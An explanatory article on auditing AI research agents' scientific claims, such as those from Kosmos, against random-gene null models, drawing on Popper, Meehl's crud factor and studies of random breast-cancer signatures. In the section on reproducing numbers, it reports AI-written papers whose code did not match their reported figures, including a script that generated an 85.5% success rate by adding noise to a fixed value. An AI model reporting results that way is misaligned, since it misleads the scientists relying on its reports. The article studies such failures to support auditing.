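# Testing AI-generated scientific claims against random-gene and random-signature null models

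## What AI research agents claim and what an audit tests

An AI research agent uses a language model to search the scientific literature, analyse data and write up claims with little human direction. In biology, many of these claims rest on a statistical association, such as earlier relapse in patients whose tumours show high activity of certain genes. Such associations are easy to find because a typical dataset covers thousands of genes in a few dozen or a few hundred samples, and some genes will correlate with almost any outcome by chance.

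A random-gene or random-signature audit tests claims of this kind. The auditor repeats the agent's analysis many times, replacing the genes the agent proposed with random ones, and counts how often the random genes perform as well. If they often do, the agent's choice was nothing special, however convincing the biological explanation for it sounds.

### From a dataset to a hundred claims

Kosmos, an agent that the San Francisco company Edison Scientific presented in November 2025, produces such claims by repeatedly analyzing data and searching papers. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks, assigning some to an agent that writes and runs analysis code and others to an agent that searches papers. It adds summaries of the results to a shared store, which its developers call a world model, and uses this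 store to propose the next cycle's tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* an average of 166 data-analysis runs and 36 literature runs per objective, involving 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. After at most 12 hours, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

Each of these write-ups makes about 25 claims, so one objective leaves the scientist with 75 to 100 to check. The links let the scientist trace a claim to its origin, but someone still has to judge it. Mitchener and colleagues say no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

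To measure accuracy, expert scientists labelled 102 statements from three Kosmos reports as supported or refuted, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for them. They judged 79.4% of the statements to be supported, with large differences between types of statement.

| Type of statement | What the expert did | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis independently | 85.5% |
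| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the interpretation followed from the results | 57.9% |

The percentages fit a split of 55, 28 and 19 statements, so the synthesis figure comes from 11 supported statements out of 19. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%.

The figure for synthesis statements matters most for an audit, because synthesis turns numbers into scientific claims. In one refuted statement, Kosmos interpreted a difference in membrane fats as a sign that the mouse brain remodels its membranes to cope with cold. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of brain membrane lipid in cold mice and 30.0% in warm ones. The evaluator did not dispute the percentages, but objected that untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%, and that nothing showed a shift of this size to be large enough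 to matter. Mitchener and colleagues attribute the weakness to a tendency to "conflate statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones".

The 85.5% for data analysis means only that an expert who ran the analysis usually got a similar result. Repeating an analysis catches coding errors (in one refuted statement, Kosmos had mixed up the values of some mice), but it cannot show whether a correct result is unusual. Suppose an agent reports a correlation of 0.5 between one gene and the response to radiation, and an expert confirms it. If a fifth of all genes in the dataset correlate just as strongly, the result is correct, but we learn very little about that gene from it.

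### Claims that no program can check

AI output is easier to check in mathematics. If an agent writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every line, regardless of how persuasive the agent's prose is. By August 2026 AI agents were solving several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems every month, according to *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. No program can check in this way that a gene predicts relapse, because the claim is about patients and only data or an experiment can provide evidence for or against it. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, describes the gap as one of cost, since checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

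Laboratory experiments can sometimes check an AI's output when no other checker is available. Anthropic had Claude design small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, and two outside companies made and tested 1,320 of the designs. Claude succeeded against 14 of the targets, but only 354 designs (27%) bound. That is a good rate for the field, where 10 to 15% is typical. Still, all of these designs had passed Claude's own computational screening, and finding out which ones bound took weeks of laboratory work.

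Agents have taken on more of the research process since Kosmos appeared. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a robot scientist with language models proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs the experiments and interprets the results (Wik, 2026, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*). Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that Claude agents found a previously unknown enzyme system in DNA data with only high-level direction from scientists. What the system does is still unknown (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*).

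Other agents also produce claims that a random-signature audit can test. *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenScientist, an open-source agent that built a survival model from proteins in blood plasma. The model then predicted survival in a group of patients whose data the evaluators had withheld. Claude Science, a research tool from Anthropic, answers plain-language questions by querying many databases at once, including the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), a large public archive of gene-activity data. With this access, a scientist can get a new claim about a set of genes almost on request.

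These agents are far from reliable on long analyses. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models the raw data of 20 published biology studies and instructions on which methods to use. The best model reproduced 48% of the requested results closely enough to preserve their biological meaning. Because the instructions specified the analyses, the benchmark did not test whether a model can judge which analyses are worth doing. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. Producing a claim this way costs much less than testing it in a laboratory, which makes a first check that needs only a computer and the original data attractive.

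### A small example

The table below illustrates the statistics with six invented patients. Each column is a patient, and each of the first seven rows is a gene. A cell *expresses* a gene when it copies the gene's DNA into RNA. Laboratories measure expression by the amount of that RNA and usually report it on a logarithmic scale, where one extra unit means twice as much RNA.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
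|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Gene 2 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Gene 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Gene 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Gene 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gene 6 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Gene 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| **Signature score (genes 1 and 2)** | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| **Months to relapse** | 8 | 14 | 22 | 30 | 41 | none by month 60 |

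Suppose an agent claims that genes 1 and 2 together predict relapse. A set of genes like this is called a *signature*. Its *signature score* combines the genes into one number per patient, which in this example is their average.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfect agreement). Across the six patients, the correlation with the signature score is 0.76 for gene 3, 0.21 for gene 6 and −0.44 for gene 7.

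The last row is *survival data*, which means times until an event, even when the event is relapse rather than death. Patient F had not relapsed by the last visit at month 60, so the time to relapse is known only to be longer than 60 months. Ordinary correlation doesn't work well for such a patient, so researchers use two other measures.

- The *hazard ratio* comes from a Cox model, the standard regression model for survival data. It is the factor by which the rate of relapse at any moment multiplies when the score rises by one unit. A value of 1 means no relationship. Here it is about 2.9.
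- The *concordance index* measures ranking. Six patients form 15 pairs, and in 13 of them the patient with the higher score relapsed first. The exceptions are A with B and D with E. The index is therefore 13/15, or 0.87, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is a perfect ranking.

To test whether an index of 0.87 could be due to chance, a statistician starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement that the effect in question does not exist. Here it could be that the score has nothing to do with relapse. In that case, all 720 ways of matching the six scores to the six outcomes would be equally likely, and 20 of them give an index of 0.87 or more. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, so here it is 20/720, or 0.028. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers conventionally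 call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so the agent's result is significant by that standard.

### Ten random signatures

An auditor now keeps the same patients, outcomes, averaging and concordance index, and changes only the genes. Excluding genes 1 and 2 leaves five genes, which form ten pairs. A real dataset has too many possible signatures to list, so the auditor draws a few thousand at random.

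| Random signature | Concordant pairs out of 15 | Concordance index |
|---|---|---|
| Genes 3 and 4 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Genes 4 and 5 | 14 | 0.93 |
| Genes 3 and 5 | 13 | 0.87 |
| Genes 3 and 6 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Genes 4 and 6 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Genes 4 and 7 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Genes 5 and 6 | 9 | 0.60 |
| Genes 3 and 7 | 8 | 0.53 |
| Genes 5 and 7 | 7 | 0.47 |
| Genes 6 and 7 | 4 | 0.27 |

The concordance index is the *test statistic*, the number used to test the claim. The ten values in the table are its *null distribution*, the values it takes when the genes are chosen at random. Three of the ten are at least as high as the agent's 0.87. The *empirical p-value* is the share of values at least that high, counting the agent's own result, which gives (3 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 0.36.

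The same signature has a p-value of 0.028 on one test and 0.36 on the other. Both are correct because the tests have different null hypotheses. The low value is evidence that the score is associated with relapse in these patients. The high value means that genes 1 and 2 are not unusual as predictors. Genes 3, 4 and 5 also tend to be higher in the patients who relapsed early, so almost any combination of these genes predicts relapse, and cancer researchers have found the same pattern in real tumours. An agent that wrote several paragraphs on why genes 1 and 2 in particular drive relapse would be explaining a pattern that many of the genes in the table share.

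Ten draws are too few for a real audit. Even if the agent's signature had outperformed all ten, the empirical p-value would have been 1/11, or about 0.09, which is above 0.05.

### The four-step checklist

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, present this kind of audit as a short checklist. They had used it to test three claims that Kosmos made in radiation biology, and found one supported, one refuted and one uncertain. They were motivated partly by the fact that language models write fluently whether or not the evidence is good, so the quality of an explanation is a poor guide to its truth. The steps are theirs, and the illustrations come from the six patients above.

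1. **State the claim so that data could prove it false.** "Genes 1 and 2 play a role in relapse" is compatible with nearly any result. "The average of genes 1 and 2 ranks patients by time to relapse better than other pairs of genes do" is not.
2. **Choose a test that addresses the claim directly.** The concordance index suits a claim about ranking patients. For a claim about how steeply the risk rises with the score, the hazard ratio is the better choice, and a signature can do well on one and poorly on the other.
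3. **Build a null distribution that fits the field**, by randomisation or simulation, to see what chance alone produces. For a two-gene signature that means other two-gene signatures from the same patients, with the same scoring.
4. **Set a threshold and give a verdict**: supported, refuted or inconclusive. At a threshold of 0.05, the signature with its 0.36 is clearly not supported. Calling it refuted would probably go too far, since six patients and ten random pairs could hardly have revealed a real advantage if there was one.

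## Stating the claim so that it can fail

The first step of Nusrat and Nusrat's checklist, stating the claim so that data could prove it false, goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper points out that no number of white swans can justify the conclusion that all swans are white. A universal statement (one about every case of some kind) never follows from reports of single cases, but one report, such as a sighting of a black swan, can be enough to show that it is false.

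Popper builds a method on this asymmetry. A scientist proposes a hypothesis, deduces predictions from it and compares them with observations. If a prediction is false, so is the hypothesis that implied it, an inference logicians call *modus tollens*. If the predictions hold, the hypothesis has passed for the time being, and Popper calls one that keeps surviving severe tests *corroborated*. Corroboration does not make a hypothesis true or even probable, because any rule for turning past successes into a probability would need its own justification, which would need another in turn.

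In Popper's view, a hypothesis belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this condition, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is true whatever the weather. Supporting evidence alone cannot make an untestable claim scientific. Popper's *Science as Falsification* gives the example of astrology, which has a huge stock of observations from horoscopes and biographies but still falls short of scientific standards. An AI research agent can find supporting papers for almost any gene, so a long list of such papers is weak evidence that its claim has survived a real test.

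Claims about gene signatures are statistical, so a single exception does not refute them the way one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. For example, a patient with a low score who relapses early does not contradict the claim that the signature predicts relapse. That claim can be contradicted only after someone specifies what number, computed from which patients, would count against it.

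### Two things called falsification

In Popper's method, researchers try to refute the hypothesis they favour. In the usual significance test of a signature, they try to reject only the null hypothesis, and they treat a low p-value as support for the signature. The two are easy to confuse because both involve trying to refute something.

*Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (Meehl, 1967) shows that better measurement can make a test harder or easier to pass, depending on what the theory predicts. A theory in physics typically predicts a value, so better instruments make the test harder to pass, because the measurement has to land in a narrower range around that value. A theory in psychology typically predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Better measurements and larger samples make that test easier to pass, because they can detect smaller differences. In *OK, I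 reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), a January post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the blogger admits to having missed this point on an earlier reading, although Meehl had put it in italics in the first paragraph.

If a theory implies that two groups differ, finding that difference does not show that the theory is true, since many other theories imply the same difference. A failed prediction is much stronger evidence against a theory than a successful one is in its favour. Meehl complained that reviewers in psychology nevertheless gave successes and failures equal weight.

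### The crud factor

Correctly predicting a difference between groups is unimpressive because such differences are everywhere. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, Meehl (1990) calls this the *crud factor*, meaning that in the social sciences, and arguably in biology, "everything correlates to some extent with everything else".

Meehl and David Lykken measured how often variables are associated with one another in a survey of 57,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota. They compared every pair of 45 variables, such as birth order, religion, career plans and hobbies. Of the 990 pairs, 92% were significantly associated, and a typical variable was associated with 41 of the other 44. For example, 83% of Baptist children said they enjoyed dancing, against 68% of Lutheran children. These group differences are real and have real, mostly unknown causes,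 so collecting more data would not remove them.

In a sample of 57,000 even a tiny association is statistically significant, so the 92% measures how common such associations are, not how strong. Meehl also reports that the clinical scales of the MMPI, a widely used personality questionnaire, typically correlate with one another at about 0.35 to 0.40, although some of them describe nearly opposite conditions. Part of that correlation probably comes from using the same questionnaire for all of them. Chance alone doesn't produce correlations that strong in large samples. In a simulation of 1,000 unrelated variables with 1,000 data points each, included in the online anthology *Everything Is Correlated*, only 0.2% of the correlations were stronger than 0.1.

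Meehl calculated how often a worthless theory would pass a significance test. In his example, a psychologist picks a theory at random, picks two unrelated variables and guesses which way they will correlate. Meehl assumes that the average correlation between variables in the field is 0.30, and he puts 37 people in each of the two groups, the median in a few journals he looked through. The test then has a 64% chance of detecting a difference, and half of the time the difference will be in the guessed direction. The worthless theory therefore succeeds about one time in three, rather than the one in twenty one might expect from the 0.05 threshold. With perfect data it would succeed half of the time. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, partly blames the reliance on such tests for the way people in these fields lose interest in theories without refuting or corroborating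 them.

Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, argue that many psychologists misunderstand the crud factor and invoke it mainly to dismiss results they dislike. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* confuses crud with noise. It compares a median correlation of 0.13 between different mental tasks with a crud range of 0 to 0.20, which it describes as nothing but noise, although Meehl used the term for real correlations. The size of the crud factor also differs between fields, so an auditor cannot apply a figure from psychology to tumours.

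There are good reasons to expect crud in gene-expression data. *The Crud Factor*, an interactive explainer, names two of them: genes work together in shared pathways, and laboratories process samples in batches, which leaves technical differences between the batches. It proposes testing a correlation against the typical background correlation in the field instead of against zero. If *r* is the observed correlation, *n* the number of samples and σ the spread of the background correlations, the test uses

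*z* = |atanh(*r*)| / √(σ² + 1/(*n* − 3)),

where atanh is a standard transformation that makes correlations behave like normally distributed numbers. Setting σ to zero gives the ordinary test.

For a correlation of 0.15 in 1,000 samples, the ordinary test gives a p-value of about two in a million. If σ is 0.1, the background test gives a p-value of 0.15, because a correlation of this size is not unusual against that background. With 10,000 samples, the background test's p-value would still be about 0.13, because more data reduces the sampling variance, 1/(*n* − 3), but not σ.

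### A prediction that can fail

A random-signature audit applies the same idea without a formula for the background. The random signatures come from the same patients and genes as the agent's signature, so pathways and batches affect both in the same way. The auditor restates the claim as a prediction that the agent's signature will achieve a higher concordance index than at least 95% of random signatures of the same size.

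This test covers both meanings of falsification. If the agent's signature outperforms fewer than 95% of the random signatures, the agent's own prediction has been falsified in Popper's sense. If it reaches 95%, the auditor can reject the null hypothesis that the signature is no better than a random draw, at a threshold of roughly 0.05. In the example with six patients, the agent's signature outperformed seven of the ten random pairs, so the prediction failed.

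The table compares this prediction with the others, assuming unlimited data and a claim with no merit. For the audit, "no merit" means that the agent might as well have drawn its genes at random.

| What the claim predicts | Chance that a claim with no merit passes |
|---|---|
| Some association, in either direction | Close to 100% |
| An association in the stated direction | About 50% |
| A better result than 95% of random signatures | About 5% |
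| One exact value, as in physics | Close to 0% |

The audit is therefore far more demanding than an ordinary significance test in a field where most variables are correlated, though less demanding than a good test in physics. Failing it does not refute a claim as conclusively as Popper's black swan refutes "all swans are white", because a signature with a real advantage can fall short of the 95% threshold in a small dataset.

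### What else could have failed

A failed prediction doesn't identify the mistake. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine are associated with this problem because both argued that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. Meehl writes out the logic for psychology, and it carries over to signatures. The prediction follows only from several statements taken together:

- the claim itself, that these genes predict relapse better than random ones
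- the scoring rule, for instance that averaging the genes is a sensible way to combine them
- the preprocessing, which should have removed technical differences and kept biological ones
- the dataset, including its records of who relapsed and when
- the assumption that nothing else is masking the effect

If the prediction is false, at least one of these is false, and logic alone cannot tell us which.

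Suppose an agent claims that high expression of gene 5 and low expression of gene 7 together predict early relapse. An auditor who averages the two genes' expression in the six patients gets a concordance index of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The claim implies subtracting gene 7 from gene 5, which gives 0.67. The poor result came from the auditor's scoring rule, so counting it against the claim would be unfair.

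An agent or its developers can explain away any failure by saying, for example, that the preprocessing was too crude or that the signature works only in younger patients. Popper conceded that such rescues are always logically possible, so he proposed a methodological rule that scientists should not use them to protect a theory from refutation. This rule is probably too strict, since some of these explanations are correct. In *Appraising and Amending Theories*, Meehl (1990) suggests that a theory deserves rescuing if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. A signature that an agent has just proposed has not yet done this. Even when a theory deserves rescuing, the repair should leave its core alone, follow from that core and lead to something new.

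An auditor can make a failed test harder to explain away in several ways. Using the agent's own scoring rule and preprocessing stops the agent's developers from blaming the auditor's choices. If the auditor scores the random signatures with the same rule, a crude rule weakens both them and the agent's signature, though not always equally, as genes 5 and 7 show. So if the agent's rule subtracts one gene from another, the rule for random pairs has to do so as well. The auditor also treats any revision meant to save a failed claim as a new claim. The signature may work in younger patients, for example, but that claim needs its own comparison with random signatures in that group, preferably in data that did not suggest the idea.

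### Reproducing the agent's number

Before testing a number, the auditor should check that it is real. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, examined how often the numbers in AI-written papers match the code behind them. Their tool gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, which lists every numerical result and figure as a separate claim. The agent looks for contradictions in the code, runs the code where reading is not enough, and gives each claim a verdict. They applied the tool to 144 papers, mostly on machine learning.

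| Verdict | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|
| Verified | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable because code was missing or insufficient | 28.8% |
| Code used different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Code followed a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
| Reported number differed from the actual output | 3.0% |

Chen and colleagues call the last three categories fabrications. Together they make up 21.2% of the claims, although the term covers any mismatch, including an ordinary bug. Some are blatant. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5% that its script had generated by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. Human experts confirmed 142 of 144 mismatches that the tool had flagged in a sample of 30 papers. Nobody searched for mismatches it had missed, so the true rate could be higher.

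Results varied widely around the average. For FARS, the newest system, 97.9% of claims were confirmed. For papers accepted by a 2025 conference for AI-authored research, only 19.8% were, mainly because the available code was not enough to confirm or refute another 68.5%. These figures may not apply to biology, where the expert evaluators of Kosmos could reproduce most of its data analyses. But they do show that reading a paper closely is a poor substitute for running its code. AI reviewers at the same conference had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the claims that the tool flagged in the papers they reviewed.

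For a random-signature audit, the auditor runs the agent's code on the original data and compares the output with the reported value. If they differ, the auditor records the discrepancy and continues with the value from the code. The code must also run on random genes, which can also reveal a hard-coded result, because a script containing one would return almost the same value for every random signature.

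When there is no usable code, the auditor has to rebuild the analysis from the agent's description. Nusrat and Nusrat reconstructed the Kosmos analyses before testing them. If the rebuilt result doesn't match the reported one, the error may be the auditor's or the agent's. Publishing the reconstruction at least lets others look for the cause of the mismatch.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

Agents rarely phrase their claims as predictions about random genes. Kosmos proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, were upstream regulators that predict how strongly certain groups of genes respond to radiation in breast cancer cells. An upstream regulator controls the response, directly or through other genes. No single number in a table of expression values measures that control, so the auditor has to restate the claim, specifying a population, the variables, a statistic, a direction and a comparison.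 Nusrat and Nusrat's test of CDO1 specifies all five.

| Part | CDO1 claim as tested |
|---|---|
| Population | 16 breast cancer cell lines |
| Variables | CDO1 expression before irradiation, and the average change in a group of radiation-induced genes 24 hours after a dose of 5 gray |
| Statistic | Correlation across the cell lines |
| Direction | Either, since the test used the absolute value |
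| Comparison | 10,000 random genes from the same dataset |

The claim can be written as "Across these 16 cell lines, CDO1 expression before irradiation correlates more strongly with the induced response than at least 95% of random genes do." Anyone with the data can check this version, though it is much less interesting than the original.

An auditor who knows which direction of correlation the agent meant should test that direction. Kosmos linked OGT to a group of genes that radiation represses, and the audit scored that group by its average change in expression, so stronger repression gives a lower score. If the claim is that lines with more OGT show stronger repression, OGT should correlate negatively with the score. A test that uses absolute values would also count a strong positive correlation as a success, although it would contradict the claim.

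### What the rewriting leaves out

The biggest loss is causation. If CDO1 regulates the response, changing CDO1 should change the response. But the two could also be correlated because both depend on something else. Kosmos had noted that the induced genes were typical of cell lines from basal-like breast cancer, a subtype of the disease. If these lines also tend to express more CDO1, the correlation could arise even if CDO1 had no effect on the response.

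Adjusting for known confounders can leave spurious effects in place. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) simulated a large population with many features that were correlated but had no causal effect on one another. An imaginary investigator still measured a spurious "direct" influence of one feature on another after removing up to eight confounders by regression.

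Stricter thresholds do not solve the problem either. According to *The Crud Factor*, the best possible rule based only on the strength of an association has an error rate of Φ(−|μ|/2σ), where μ is the size of the causal signal, σ is the spread of the background and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When |μ| = σ, the error rate is 31%. Reducing it further requires a different kind of study. For CDO1, a laboratory could silence the gene in some cells and randomly chosen genes in others, then irradiate them all.

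Human scientists also blur the distinction between correlation and causation. Calvin Isch and colleagues found causal language in 46.3% of 194,631 social-science articles that used only data from a single point in time, according to a Silicon Canals report on their August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Language models learn from text like this, so an agent that writes "regulates" when it has measured only a correlation may be following common usage.

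The rewritten CDO1 claim also does not cover patients, other doses or later time points. The audit can support only the rewritten claim, but a reader who sees "supported" beside the original sentence will assume that the verdict applies to all of it. An auditor should therefore list such omissions next to the verdict.

Before computing anything, the auditor has to write down the five parts, the threshold, the rules for excluding samples and how to handle missing values. Otherwise the auditor has the same freedom that makes the agent's claims hard to trust. For example, an auditor who chooses between the concordance index and the hazard ratio after seeing both can sometimes reach either verdict. A dated file that others can inspect is enough to prevent this.

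### A claim too vague to audit

Some claims cannot be rewritten so that a test could show them to be false. Suppose an agent concludes that "altered metabolism contributes to radiation resistance in a subset of breast cancers". This sounds like a finding, and a reader could easily find papers that agree with it.

The auditor first looks for the population and finds only "a subset". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* discusses the statement "unicorns exist", which nobody can refute by failing to find a unicorn in one place. Similarly, a negative result in one group of tumours can't refute a claim about "a subset", because the claim could still hold in another group. The other terms are also vague. "Metabolism" could refer to any of dozens of gene sets, and "altered" allows both higher and lower expression. "Resistance" could mean cell survival, tumour regrowth or relapse,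 and "contributes to" sets no minimum effect size.

The auditor could fill the gaps by guessing. Four plausible gene sets, three measures of resistance, three tumour subtypes and two directions give 72 versions of the claim. Even if none had any merit, each would have about a 5% chance of beating 95% of random signatures, so three or four would probably pass. An auditor who picked one of those would be confirming their own claim instead of the original.

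The auditor should look in the agent's code for the analysis that prompted the claim. For example, the agent may have correlated the average of 20 metabolic genes with cell survival in basal-like lines. The auditor can test that specific result and apply the verdict only to it. If the code contains no such analysis, the auditor should ask the agent which result would prove the claim wrong. Until the agent answers, the auditor should label the claim "not testable as stated" rather than "inconclusive", which would wrongly suggest that more data could settle the question.

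## Why random gene sets often predict outcome

In some tumour datasets, most random sets of genes are significantly associated with how long patients live. Breast cancer is the best-known case. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, questioned the evidence that hundreds of studies had used to argue that a mechanism matters in human cancer. These studies found genes whose expression changes with the mechanism in mice or cultured cells, then showed that these genes predict survival in patients. Few of them had checked whether randomly chosen genes would predict survival too.

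### Signatures with no reason to work

Venet and colleagues used data on 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute (NKI). For each signature they computed the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of its genes that captures the most variation between patients. They split the patients into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half and compared their survival.

Venet and colleagues began with three gene signatures from outside cancer research. The first consists of genes whose expression in blood cells changes when people laugh after a meal, the second of genes whose expression changes in the brains of mice that have lost fights with other mice, and the third of genes whose expression differs between skin fibroblasts (connective-tissue cells) from different parts of the body. All three predicted survival in breast cancer. To check whether these results were flukes,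 they tested a large public collection of signatures from all fields of biomedicine, and then random signatures of the same sizes.

| Genes tested | p below 0.05 | p below 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,890 signatures from the public collection | 67% | 23% |
| Random signatures of the same sizes | 77% | 30% |
| Single genes | 26% | not given |

If gene expression were unrelated to survival, the first column would show about 5% throughout. Larger random signatures reached p < 0.05 more often. More than 90% of those with over 100 genes did, and at the two largest sizes, 714 and 1,345 genes, all 1,000 did.

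Venet and colleagues compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random signatures of the same size. Forty-two of the 47 were associated with survival, but only 18 did better than 95% of their random counterparts, and 11 did worse than the median random signature.

As in the example of the six invented patients, the two kinds of test, which statisticians call *self-contained* and *competitive*, have different null hypotheses. In this cohort, even a p-value of 0.00001 for survival is almost no evidence that a signature is better than a random one, since 30% of random signatures do at least as well. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* reports similar p-values from a rerun with 48,000 random signatures in the same patients.

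### One variable behind most genes

Countries with more television sets per household have longer life expectancy because both rise with wealth. Venet and colleagues use this comparison to explain why random gene sets often predict outcome. In breast tumours, *proliferation*, meaning how many of the cells are dividing, plays the role of wealth. Doctors have used it for decades to predict the course of the disease.

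To measure proliferation, Venet and colleagues started from PCNA, a protein that encircles DNA and helps to copy it. They picked the 1% of genes (131 of 13,077) whose expression rose and fell most closely with that of PCNA across 36 healthy human tissues. A tumour's *meta-PCNA index* is the median expression of these genes in the tumour. Because they chose the genes without using patient survival data, they could not have tuned the index to predict survival.

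In the NKI patients, 58% of all measured genes correlated significantly with the index. Most of these genes have no known role in cell division, and many of the correlations are weak. A signature can nevertheless turn weak correlations into a strong one. Suppose that each gene correlates with proliferation at *r*, always in the same direction, and that everything else affecting the genes is independent from one gene to the next. The average of *k* such genes then correlates with proliferation at

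*r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/*k*).

With *r* = 0.2, a single gene predicts proliferation poorly. An average of 10 genes correlates with it at 0.54, and an average of 100 genes at 0.90, because averaging largely cancels out the other influences and keeps the shared one. In real data, some genes rise with proliferation and others fall, so they partly cancel each other in a plain average. The first principal component can avoid this by giving the two groups opposite signs.

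Venet and colleagues tested the explanation by removing proliferation from the data. For each gene, they fitted a straight line that predicted its expression from the meta-PCNA index, and kept only the residuals. The association with survival then dropped sharply for the published signatures, although a few stayed strong. Any adjustment might weaken an association, so they repeated the procedure after shuffling the index among patients, and the associations persisted. In the unadjusted data, a signature's correlation with the index accounted for about 90% of the variation in hazard ratios among the 47 signatures.

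Other researchers had tried to rule out proliferation as the explanation by deleting known cell-cycle genes from their signatures. This doesn't work because many genes weakly correlated with proliferation remain, and averaging them still produces a proliferation signal. Venet and colleagues showed this with a published signature of embryonic stem cells. After they deleted every gene on three lists of cell-cycle genes, the remaining genes were still far more correlated with the proliferation index than the average gene was.

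Independent evidence supports the mechanism. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* (Wirapati, Sotiriou and colleagues, 2008) combined many datasets and found 524 genes associated with survival under a strict correction for multiple testing. Of these, 71% were strongly co-expressed with proliferation genes, and 26% with the gene for the oestrogen receptor, which marks a major division between types of breast cancer. Because so many genes are associated with survival, laboratories kept publishing signatures that shared few genes but predicted about equally well. *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer* (Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, 2005) found 1,234 genes related to outcome in data from 96 patients, and showed that groups of 70 lower-ranked genes often predicted outcome as well as the top 70.

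Venet and colleagues stress that they have not shown that proliferation drives breast cancer. Signatures can also still be useful to doctors, because a test can predict relapse accurately even if it provides no information about the mechanism. Some signals are independent of proliferation. For example, immune genes help predict outcome in tumours without the oestrogen receptor.

### Thirty-four tumour datasets

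If proliferation fully explained why random gene sets predict survival, they should do so in most cancers, and adjusting for proliferation should remove the association. Shimoni (2018) tested both predictions in *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival*, using 34 datasets from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. For each dataset, Shimoni drew 5,000 random sets of 64 genes, split the patients by each set's first principal component, as Venet and colleagues had done, and counted how often survival differed significantly between the two groups. Shimoni used random splits of the patients to set the significance threshold so that 5% of the gene sets should pass by chance.

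| Tumour type | Significant random sets | After adjusting for proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Glioma (two kinds pooled) | 99% | 88% |
| Clear-cell kidney cancer | 82% | 68% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 43% | 6% |
| Liver cancer | 34% | 4% |
| Breast cancer | 21% | 14% |
| Ovarian cancer | 4% | 4% |
| Prostate cancer | 1% | 1% |

Shimoni counted 17 datasets with an excess of significant random sets, 10 compatible with the 5% expected by chance, and 7 with a deficit. The stated cut-off of 0.05 would give 18, 6 and 10, so the reported counts fit a stricter one. Neither prediction did well, because many cancers showed no excess and, among the 17 that did, the adjustment removed it only in liver and pancreatic cancer. The adjustment failed even in breast cancer, although it had worked well on the NKI patients.

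Shimoni suggests that hidden subtypes are often responsible. If a dataset mixes two kinds of tumour that differ in the expression of thousands of genes, almost any random gene set will contain some of those genes and so tend to separate the two kinds. If one kind is deadlier, the set will predict survival even if none of its genes affects survival. For example, the pooled glioma dataset combines glioblastoma with lower-grade tumours that have a much better prognosis. By contrast, colon and rectal cancer have similar survival, and pooling them produced no excess of predictive random sets.

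The same idea can explain a deficit, where fewer than 5% of random sets are significant. The expectation that 5% of meaningless splits will be significant assumes that the splits differ from one another. If nearly all random sets divide the patients in the same way, they get nearly the same p-value, and hardly any will be significant if the two groups happen to survive equally long. Shimoni's smaller excesses are also less certain than they look, because the significance test behind the counts treats the random sets as independent. An excess such as the 18% in thymoma, a rare tumour of the thymus, could come from one shared split that was associated with survival by chance.

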